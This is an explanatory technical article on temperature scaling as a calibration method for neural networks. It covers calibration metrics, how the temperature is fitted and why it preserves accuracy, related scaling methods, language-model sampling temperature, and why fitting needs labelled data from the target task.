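# Temperature scaling as a calibration baseline for neural networks, and why it needs labelled data from the target task

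## Confidence, calibration and how they are measured

Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities that a trained neural network attaches to its predictions. It divides the network's raw output scores by a single fitted number, the temperature, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), and it has since become the usual baseline against which researchers compare new corrections. Fitting the temperature normally requires examples with known correct answers from the task on which the network will run, and these are often unavailable.

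### From logits to a confidence

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this by computing one number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and a higher logit means that the network favours that class more. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

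$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Suppose an image produces logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, here cat, and its confidence is that probability, 0.665. Only the differences between logits matter (12, 11 and 10 would give the same result), and wider differences give higher confidence.

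### Calibration and accuracy

Nothing in the softmax formula guarantees that a network is right on 66.5% of the occasions when its confidence is 66.5%. A network for which this does hold, at every level of confidence, is calibrated. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words: of all the predictions with 80% confidence, 80% are right.

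Calibration is separate from accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs of skin lesions with 99% confidence in every answer and gets 900 right. An accuracy of 90% may be very good for the task, but 99% confidence implies about 10 mistakes, and the classifier made 100. A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases to a doctor would refer none of those mistakes. A much less accurate classifier that gets 600 right, with 60% confidence in every answer, is perfectly calibrated.

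### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Confidence varies continuously, so a test set rarely contains two predictions with exactly the same value, and researchers can't check the definition at each value. Instead, they sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal; points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

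Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total. The table gives a worked example with 100 invented predictions in three bins.

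| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 55% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 60% to 80% | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Above 80% | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 15 | 7.5 |

The last column adds up to 11.5 percentage points, an ECE of 0.115. The model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. ECE counts both errors because it takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging. Most published work uses 15 equal-width bins. Despite the criticism described below, papers still usually report ECE, according to the textbook-style introduction *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026).

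### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two older measures need no bins, because they score each prediction separately and then average. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

If the image above shows a cat, it contributes −log 0.665, or 0.41. If it shows a dog, it contributes 1.41. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single data point can therefore shift the whole average, which is a problem when some labels are wrong. Most classifiers are also trained to minimise this quantity, under the name cross-entropy.

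The Brier score is the squared distance between the probabilities and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For the same image it is 0.335² + 0.245² + 0.090² = 0.18 if the animal is a cat, and 1.02 if it is a dog. Some authors divide by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

Both measures are strictly proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. If an event happens 70% of the time, the average NLL (lower is better) is 0.61 for a forecast of 70%, 0.76 for an overconfident forecast of 90% and 0.69 for an underconfident forecast of 50%.

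The expected value of a proper score is the sum of a calibration error and a term that depends on how informative the predictions are about the outcome. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to estimate calibration error without bins. Because of the second term, a model can lower its NLL by becoming more accurate, without becoming better calibrated. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy for image classifiers. Measuring calibration alone therefore requires a metric like ECE.

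### Weaknesses of ECE

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Merging the table's three bins into one gives an average confidence of 78.5% and an accuracy of 69%, so the ECE falls from 11.5 points to 9.5 with no change in the model. Errors can also cancel inside a bin. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024), half the scores in a bin are 0.35 and half are 0.65, while the true rate is 0.5 for all of them. The averages agree, so the bin's error is zero, although every score is off by 0.15. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add to it. They also measured an already recalibrated network on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 15 bins the calibration error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that.

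With limited data, ECE is biased in the other direction, upward. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 80% confidence, exactly eight will be right only about 30% of the time, and chance alone will produce a gap of nearly 10 points on average between accuracy and confidence. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, the average gap shrinks to about 1 point. ECE ignores the sign of the gaps, so positive and negative ones don't cancel out. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with samples of 200 predictions and found that ECE was systematically large. The bias is worst for well-calibrated models, which are the ones being compared when correction methods are evaluated.

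The way calibration error is estimated can change which correction method appears best. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three correction methods, including temperature scaling, for each of ten image networks. The choice matched that of a more careful estimate for only three networks, compared with seven for their own variant of ECE, which adapts the number of bins to the data. They also found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions than with bins of equal width. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that the squared form of the error cannot be estimated consistently without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence.

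ECE also covers only the predicted class. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that gives a 50% chance of a benign tumour, 10% of an aggressive cancer and 40% of various other conditions. The patient has good reason to care whether the 10% is right, but ECE does not test it. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) compared measures that differed in whether they covered all the classes and in other choices, such as the type of bin. They found that the ranking of correction methods changed drastically with the measure. Even for predicted classes, ECE can hide miscalibration because it pools the classes together. Suppose a model always has 60% confidence, and is right on 20% of the images it labels "cat" and on all of those it labels "dog". If it uses the two labels equally often, its overall accuracy is 60% and its ECE is zero.

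A useless model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. On a set of images that is half cats and half dogs, a model that ignores the image and always gives each class a probability of 0.5 is calibrated, as Kumar and colleagues observe. A model that is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence also has an ECE of zero, but its negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for the constant model. An ECE figure therefore means little without accuracy or a proper score such as NLL.

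### Training, calibration and test data

These measures all compare probabilities with correct answers, so they need labelled data. Researchers usually divide the labelled examples into three sets that do not overlap. The training set is for fitting the network, and the calibration set, which many papers call the validation set, is for fitting any later correction, such as a temperature. The test set is only for measurement.

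Fitting the correction on the training set would leave overconfidence on new data mostly uncorrected. A large network is right on nearly all the examples it trained on, so its high confidence roughly matches its accuracy there, and the fitted correction would change little. Fitting on the test set makes the measured error too low, because the correction adapts partly to random variation in that sample.

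For CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. They assumed that all three sets came from the same distribution. Many benchmarks have only a public training set and a public test set, so the calibration examples must come from one of them. Ashukha and colleagues point out that taking them from the training set makes it hard to compare the resulting models directly with models trained on the full set, while taking them from the test set makes the measurements noisier. They split the test set in half at random, fitted the temperature on each half and measured on the other, and averaged the results over five such splits. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used a random 20% of ImageNet's validation images to fit the temperature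 and reported results on the remaining 80%.

### The 2017 observation of overconfidence

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues later found that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100 they compared LeNet, a five-layer network with a 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design then about a year old. The ResNet was more accurate, with an error rate of 27.8% against LeNet's 44.9%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5% against LeNet's 4.9%. LeNet's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, while the ResNet's average confidence was far above its accuracy.

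Guo and colleagues varied one feature of the networks at a time to look for causes of miscalibration, though they did not claim to have shown causation. ECE rose when they added layers and when they widened them. It was also higher with batch normalization, which stabilises training by rescaling the signals inside the network, and with little weight decay, a penalty on large weights that designers had largely given up. Increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best.

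*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* attributes overconfidence to training networks to minimize negative log-likelihood (NLL). Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still reduce its training NLL by raising its confidence, and a larger network has more capacity to do so. Its confidence is then too high on new data. Minimizing a proper score such as NLL guarantees calibration only with unlimited data, and these networks were overfitting a finite training set. Late in one CIFAR-100 run, the network's accuracy improved while its probabilities got worse, with test error falling from 29% to 27% as test NLL rose.

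Later networks have not all followed this pattern. Minderer and colleagues found that newer image models, notably the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were both more accurate and well calibrated. Language models show overconfidence again after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions and found that tuning, together with the chat format, raised accuracy by about 5 points and ECE by about 16. Some recent image models are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that ConvNeXt was underconfident on ImageNet, with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for a less accurate Vision Transformer. A general-purpose correction must therefore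 be able to raise confidence as well as lower it.

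## How temperature scaling works and why it keeps accuracy unchanged

Temperature scaling adds one step between a network's logits and its softmax function: it divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature $T$. The probability of class $k$ becomes

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

or, for the whole list of logits $z$, softmax($z/T$). A temperature of 1 leaves the original probabilities as they are. A temperature above 1 narrows the differences between logits and so lowers confidence, while one below 1 widens them and raises it.

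Suppose a network gives an image logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for fox. The table shows the rounded probabilities at four temperatures.

| Temperature | Logits after division | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

At a temperature of 1, cat is 7.4 times as probable as dog. At a temperature of 2, it is $\sqrt{7.4} \approx 2.7$ times as probable. Temperature scaling raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power $1/T$, so the change in confidence depends on the original confidence. In a two-class problem, a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 99% to 91%, 90% to 75%, and 60% to 55%.

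As the temperature grows without limit, the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the class with the highest logit approaches 1. Confidence can therefore take any value between $1/K$ and 1.

Some models output probabilities but not logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that temperature scaling can still be applied to them. The logarithm of a probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, and subtracting such a constant doesn't change the output of softmax. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the new total therefore gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$ before applying softmax. For the image above at a temperature of 2, the square roots of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 are about 0.93, 0.34 and 0.13. Dividing them by their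 sum gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as in the table.

### Why the predictions stay the same

Temperature scaling divides all of an input's logits by the same positive number, so their order doesn't change. Softmax gives a higher probability to a higher logit, so the order of the probabilities doesn't change either. For every input and every temperature, the predicted class and the ranking of all the other classes stay the same, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Guo and colleagues measured test error before and after temperature scaling for 19 combinations of network and dataset, and it was identical each time.

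Accuracy is the same at every temperature, so it can't be used to find the right one. Researchers sometimes use a model's probabilities to estimate the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on a task. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) proves that, for two-class models, changing only the temperature can move this estimate to any value between 0 and 50% while the model's actual error rate stays fixed.

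With three or more classes, temperature scaling can still change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another has 0.60, 0.40 and almost 0. At a temperature of 2, their confidences become 0.47 and 0.55, so the order reverses. The predictions stay the same, but a clinic that sends its least confident cases to a doctor might now send different ones. This can't happen with two classes, because confidence then depends only on the size of the difference between the two logits.

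### Fitting the temperature

The usual way to choose the temperature is to minimise negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the calibration set. The network itself stays fixed. It runs once on every calibration example, and the fitting program stores the logits and the correct labels. The program then treats the NLL as a function of one unknown, which is easier to handle as the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$:

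$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i,y_i}\right]$$

Here $z_{ik}$ is the logit of class $k$ for example $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct class. The last step is to find the $\beta$ that minimizes $L(\beta)$ and set $T = 1/\beta$.

In an invented example, a two-class network gives a logit of 4 to its predicted class and 0 to the other on all 100 calibration examples. It is right on 80 of them, so its confidence of 98% is far too high. The NLL is 0.82 at a temperature of 1, and 0.53 at both 2 and 5. The minimum lies between 2 and 5, where the confidence equals the accuracy of 80%. This requires $4\beta = \log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, so the inverse temperature $\beta$ is 0.35 and the temperature is about 2.9, with an NLL of 0.50.

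In real data the logits differ between examples and no such formula exists, but the search is still easy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that $L(\beta)$ is convex, meaning its curve never bends downward, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Their proof uses the second derivative, which measures how the slope changes. It equals the variance of the logits under the rescaled probabilities, averaged over the calibration examples, and a variance is never negative.

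Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the loss is convex in $\beta = 1/T$ but not in $T$. As a function of $T$, the loss still has a single minimum, but parts of its graph can curve downward. Most existing programs search over $T$, whereas Berta and colleagues recommend bisection on $\beta$. Each step computes the slope at the midpoint of an interval and keeps the half that contains the minimum, which is the upper half if the slope is negative and the lower half if it is positive. Twenty steps shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. In tests on tabular data, their program was faster than four existing ones and reached an equal or lower test loss. Speed matters mainly to people who refit the temperature many times, since Guo and colleagues already needed only about ten iterations and a fraction of a second.

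A best temperature does not always exist. If the network classifies every calibration example correctly, raising its confidence always lowers the loss, and the fitted temperature falls toward zero. In practice, this usually means that the calibration set is too small. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a single misclassified example rules this out and makes the solution unique. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training networks that need no later correction, adds the condition that the logit of the correct class must, on average, exceed the mean of all the logits. Any useful classifier meets this condition, but the network in the invented case would fail it if it were right on only 40 of its 100 examples. The correct class would then have an average logit of 1.6, below the mean of 2, and the loss would keep falling as the temperature rose, because assigning 50% to each class would give a lower loss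 than the network's predictions at any finite temperature.

### What the fitted temperature achieves

At the minimum the slope of $L(\beta)$ is zero, and Mattei and Loureiro rewrite that slope in a form that explains what the fit does:

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\text{observed loss} - \text{implied loss}\right)$$

The observed loss is the NLL on the calibration labels. The implied loss is the expected NLL if the correct classes occurred with the model's predicted probabilities. In the invented case at a temperature of 1, a confidence of 98% implies a loss of 0.09, but the observed loss is 0.82. The slope is positive, so $\beta$ must come down and the temperature must go up. At a temperature of 2.9, both losses are 0.50 and the search stops. Statisticians call this moment matching because the fit makes the model's implied average equal to the same average in the data.

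The temperature can also be chosen without minimizing the loss. Mattei and Loureiro describe expectation consistency, a 2023 method from Clarté and colleagues that chooses the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy on the calibration set. Its results were competitive with those from minimizing the loss, and better on some synthetic tasks. In the invented case, both methods give the same temperature because every example has the same logits, but in general their temperatures differ somewhat.

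Fitting the temperature satisfies only one equation, but calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level. A model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others can satisfy the equation and still be miscalibrated on both. Whether a single temperature is enough therefore depends on how the error varies across inputs.

Berta and colleagues consider a simple case in which temperature scaling removes the calibration error completely. Two classes are equally common, and their logits are normally distributed with means $m$ and $-m$ and the same variance $s^2$. The right temperature is then $s^2/(2m)$. For example, with means of 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 4, it is 16/4, or 4. If one class is more common than the other, the correction also needs an added constant. If the variances differ, it needs a term in the square of the logit, according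 to *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025). Real logits rarely meet these simple conditions, and Mattei and Loureiro regard it as an open question why temperature scaling works as well as it does.

### Temperature and entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally probable. For the cat image, entropy rises from 0.44 at a temperature of 1 to 0.83 at a temperature of 2, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof that the entropy of a single prediction never falls as the temperature rises, and the same holds for most other reasonable measures of uncertainty.

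They also describe temperature scaling as the smallest change to a prediction that reaches a given entropy. Among all predictions with that entropy, the rescaled one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In one of their examples, the original probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the target entropy is 0.9. The closest prediction with that entropy is roughly 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12, which is the result of scaling the original with a temperature of about 2.7.

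These results hold for one prediction at a time, and averages over many predictions can behave differently. Suppose a two-class model gives class A a probability of 99% on half of its inputs and 10% on the other half, for an average of 54.5%. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become 91% and 25%, and the average rises to 57.9%. Each prediction is less certain, yet the predicted shares of the two classes are further from equal. Anyone who uses the probabilities to estimate how common each class is should therefore recheck that estimate after changing the temperature.

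### Platt, vector and matrix scaling

Temperature scaling belongs to a family of corrections that rescale the logits linearly. The oldest is Platt scaling, for two-class models with a single logit $z$. It replaces $z$ with $az + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted on held-out data, and converts the result into a probability with the sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-(az+b)})$. Setting $b$ to zero and $a$ to $1/T$ gives temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues introduced two versions for any number of classes, which replace the list of logits $z$ with $Wz + b$. In matrix scaling, $W$ is a full $K \times K$ matrix, so each new logit is a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant. In vector scaling, $W$ is diagonal, so each class has its own multiplier and constant.

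| Method | New logit of a class | Fitted numbers with 100 classes | Keeps every prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Old logit divided by $T$ | 1 | Yes |
| Vector scaling | Old logit times the class's own multiplier, plus a constant | 200 | Not in general |
| Matrix scaling | Weighted sum of all the old logits, plus a constant | 10,100 | Not in general |

Vector scaling can change a prediction. For example, if an image has logits of 4 for cat and 3.5 for dog, and the fitted multipliers are 0.5 and 0.6, the new logits are 2.0 and 2.1, so the prediction switches from cat to dog. The constant $b$ in Platt scaling can also change predictions, because it moves the point at which the model switches from one class to the other.

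Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a member of this family never changes a prediction, so that $Wz + b$ has the same highest class as $z$ for every possible list of logits $z$, then it produces the same probabilities as temperature scaling at some temperature.

The proof applies the correction to logits with ties for first place, which the correction must preserve. If all the logits are zero, every class ties, so all the constants in $b$ must be equal, and softmax ignores a constant that is the same for every class. Next, two or three chosen classes have a logit of 1 and the rest have 0. Comparing these cases shows that, to keep the chosen classes tied, each class's logit must contribute the same amount to every *other* class. That shared contribution shifts all the new logits equally, so it cancels as well. This leaves only the extra amount that each class's logit contributes to its own class.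 A tie among all the classes shows that the extra must be the same for every class, and a case with a single highest logit shows that it must be positive. The remaining correction therefore multiplies every logit by the same positive number, which is temperature scaling.

The same result holds for Dirichlet calibration, a method from 2019 that applies a matrix to the log-probabilities instead of the logits. But the theorem covers all possible logits, so a particular fitted matrix might still leave every prediction in a given test set unchanged. A changed prediction can also be an improvement. When Guo and colleagues tested a network that classified car models, vector scaling cut its error slightly, from 14.28% to 14.15%, although matrix scaling raised it to 17.98%. Because of the theorem, someone who wants a guarantee in advance that the correction will leave accuracy unchanged can use temperature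 scaling or a nonlinear method, such as one that computes a different temperature for each input, but no other linear method.

### Why a trained network still needs a new temperature

Temperature scaling minimises NLL, which most classifiers were already trained to minimise. Dividing the logits by $T$ is equivalent to dividing the last layer's weights and biases by $T$, and training can already adjust those. It may therefore seem odd that temperature scaling can still help.

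Training sets the scale of the logits on examples that the network overfits, so the network becomes too confident on new ones. When Guo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, the best temperature for the validation data rose throughout training, while the entropy of the uncorrected predictions steadily fell. Fitting the temperature on new examples corrects the scale, with little overfitting because only one number is fitted.

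Berta and colleagues add a second reason, which concerns when to stop training. Besides calibration error, the expected NLL includes refinement error, which reflects how well the predictions separate the classes. When they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, calibration error began to grow while refinement error was still falling. Stopping when validation loss is lowest, as is common, is therefore a compromise that minimises neither error. They also proved that the two minima can differ in logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so the effect is not limited to deep networks.

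Temperature scaling does not change refinement error. Multiplying the scaled logits by $T$ would recover the original predictions, so no information about the classes is lost. Berta and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring calibration during training and stopping when the validation loss *after* temperature scaling is lowest. They trained two kinds of network ten times on each of three image datasets, and this rule generally gave a lower test loss than stopping at the lowest unscaled validation loss and fitting a temperature afterwards.

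Overfitting may not fully explain overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro cite theoretical work on logistic regression in which calibration does not simply get worse as the number of parameters grows. The best temperature also depends on other training choices. *LiST* trains networks under a limit on how fast their outputs can change as the input changes. Networks trained under a strict limit are underconfident and have a best temperature below 1, while those trained under a loose limit are overconfident and have a best temperature above 1. If the best temperature varies continuously between these extremes, some limit must make it exactly 1, and temperature scaling would not improve a network trained under that limit. Finding that limit still requires training several networks, whereas fitting a temperature takes less than a second.

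### From Cox to Guo

According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox used the same one-parameter model in 1958 to test forecasts of yes-or-no events, not to correct them. Cox fitted the multiplier $\beta$ and tested whether it differed from 1. If it was above 1, he wrote, the probabilities "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough". Such probabilities are now called underconfident, and correcting them takes a temperature below 1. If the multiplier is between 0 and 1, the probabilities vary too much.

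Medical researchers still use this test, usually with an added constant, and call the multiplier the calibration slope. *K-CVD as the Best-Calibrated ASCVD Risk Equation Among Three Country-Specific Equations*, a study of 9,532 Chinese adults, fits a slope and a constant to adapt equations for the risk of heart disease and stroke to a new population. A slope below 1 again means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope of 0.5 corresponds to a temperature of 2. The test can miss some miscalibration. *COX calibration analysis*, part of the documentation for the calibration package calzone, gives the example of a model that is overconfident at high and low probabilities and underconfident in the middle, which can have a slope of exactly 1 and a constant of exactly 0. One-number corrections can also fail to fix such a model, since a fitted temperature of 1 would leave its predictions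 unchanged.

Platt (1999) developed Platt scaling to get probabilities from support vector machines (SVMs), which were popular classifiers in the 1990s. An SVM outputs a score whose sign gives the predicted class, but no probability. SVMs are efficient partly because their predictions depend on only a small share of the training examples, and a similar model trained to produce probabilities directly would lose this property. Platt instead trained the SVM as usual and then fitted a sigmoid function to turn its scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling likewise leaves the trained model unchanged and fits a function to its outputs afterwards.

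In *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, Lin, Lin and Weng later proved that Platt's two-number fit is also a convex problem. They replaced his fitting program, which did not always reach the minimum, but kept the softer targets he used in place of the labels 1 and 0 to prevent extreme probabilities. With ten positive examples, for instance, the target for each is 11/12, or about 0.92. These targets give the fit a finite solution even if the scores separate the two classes perfectly.

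The word "temperature" comes from physics. In a system at temperature $T$, the probability of a state with energy $E$ is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, so a hot system spreads over many states and a cold one settles into the state with the lowest energy. Softmax with a temperature is the same formula, with the negative of the logit as the energy. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised this form of softmax in machine learning in 2015 through distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the probabilities of a large one.

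Two years later Guo and colleagues reduced Platt scaling to a single multiplier shared by all classes, called the method "temperature scaling" and applied it to deep networks. They knew of no earlier use of it for calibrating probabilistic models. Cox's test was similar, but they turned the idea into a routine correction and compared it with more complicated ones. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, now offers temperature scaling alongside Platt scaling.

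### The sampling temperature of language models

Users of language models know "temperature" as a setting that makes the output more or less random. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, divides the logits by the temperature, turns the results into probabilities and samples the next token from them. At a temperature of 1 the model uses its original probabilities, and as the temperature approaches 0 it always picks the most probable token, as *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains.

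Sampling temperature uses the same formula as temperature scaling, but for a different purpose. Calibrating a model means fitting the temperature to labelled examples so that the model's probabilities match how often it is right. People generating text instead set the temperature by hand, according to taste, without using labels. The two values therefore need not agree. An overconfident language model might need a calibration temperature of 2, while its users get the best answers with a sampling temperature well below 1.

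A long text is also a series of predictions, one for each token. One could in principle apply a temperature to whole texts, by raising the probability of each possible text to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum of the results. That sum has too many terms to compute, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. Practical systems instead apply the temperature to each token separately. Karan and Du (2025) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this gives a different result, contrary to a common misconception.

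A small example similar to theirs shows the difference between applying a temperature to whole texts and applying it token by token. Suppose only three texts are possible. One begins with A and has a probability of 0.44, and two begin with B and have a probability of 0.28 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. For whole texts the squares are 0.194, 0.078 and 0.078, so the model begins with A 55% of the time. Token by token, the model squares the total probability of each first token, 0.44 for A and 0.56 for B, and begins with A only 38% of the time. Token-by-token sampling favours B because two texts begin with it, although each is less probable than the one that begins with A. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two procedures agree only in special cases. Each token-by-token step divides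 by its own total, and the procedures agree only if the product of these totals is the same for every possible text.

A higher sampling temperature can therefore make whole texts *less* varied. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model of two-token texts in which entropy falls, rises and falls again as the temperature changes in one direction. In a more lopsided invented example, the first token is A with a probability of 60% or B with 40%. After A, any of 100 continuations is equally likely, and after B only one is possible. Temperature doesn't affect these continuations, so it changes only the probabilities of the first token. At a temperature of 0.5, A has a probability of 69%, and the entropy of the whole text equals that of about 45 equally likely texts. This falls to 31 texts at a temperature of 1, and to 25 at a temperature of 2, where A has a probability of only 55%. Raising the temperature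 makes the choice of first token more even, but it also produces more texts that start with B, which all have the same continuation.

How often this happens in real language models is unknown, and Mattei and Loureiro leave the question to future research. The problem doesn't arise when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, because the model then makes a single prediction from a fixed list. A fitted temperature works in that case just as it does for an image classifier.

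## Why the temperature must be fitted on labelled data from the target task

A network's logits do not determine its best temperature. Take an invented two-class model that gives its predicted class a logit of 3 and the other class a logit of 0, whatever the input. Its confidence is always 95.3%. If it is right on a share $a$ of its inputs, the best temperature brings its confidence to $a$, which requires

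$$T = \frac{3}{\log\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}$$

| Accuracy | Best temperature | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.16 | Falls from 95.3% to 80% |
| 95% | 1.02 | Falls from 95.3% to 95% |
| 98% | 0.77 | Rises from 95.3% to 98% |

The model's outputs are the same in all three rows, so someone with only the outputs, even millions of them, could not tell whether to lower the confidence, raise it or leave it alone.

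The same problem arises when logits vary from input to input, as real ones do. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy*, described earlier, shows that temperature alone can give a two-class model any average confidence between 50% and 100%. For any accuracy in that range, some temperature therefore makes the average confidence match it, but we can't tell from the logits alone which temperature is right.

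At an accuracy of 50% the logarithm in the formula is zero, so the temperature would have to be infinite. Below 50% the formula gives a negative temperature, for example −7.4 at an accuracy of 40%. Dividing by a negative number reverses the order of the logits, which would switch every prediction. A positive temperature, however high, cannot bring the confidence below 50%, which is still 10 points above the accuracy of 40%.

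With more classes, the accuracy limit is lower. If a ten-class model gives one class a logit of 3 and the other nine a logit of 0, a finite temperature exists whenever accuracy is above 10%. In general, as stated earlier, the logit of the correct class must on average exceed the mean of all the logits. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020), which adapts the method to image segmentation, proves that no positive solution exists otherwise. *SupportCal* (2026), a calibration method for language models, derives a weighted version of the condition from the slope of the loss at an inverse temperature of zero. Because the loss is convex, if it does not fall there, it can't fall at higher inverse temperatures.

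### What the labels contribute

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) from the previous section splits into two parts:

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_{ik}} \;-\; \beta\,\bar z_{\text{correct}}$$

The first part uses only the logits. The second uses a single number from the labels, $\bar z_{\text{correct}}$, the average logit of the correct class. In *Attended Temperature Scaling*, Mozafari, Gomes and colleagues (2018) set the slope to zero and found that the best temperature makes this number equal to the average logit implied by the scaled probabilities. In the example, the average logit of the correct class is 2.4 at an accuracy of 80%, 2.85 at 95% and 2.94 at 98%. Unlabelled inputs are enough to compute the implied average at any temperature, but computing $\bar z_{\text{correct}}$ requires the labels.

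Correct predictions lower the fitted temperature, because more confidence would have reduced their loss, and wrong predictions usually raise it. The fitted temperature therefore depends on the balance between the two. *PseudoCal* (2023), a method for target tasks without labels, also splits the loss into correct and wrong predictions. It calls the temperature fitted on labelled target data the "Oracle", because it can't be computed without those labels.

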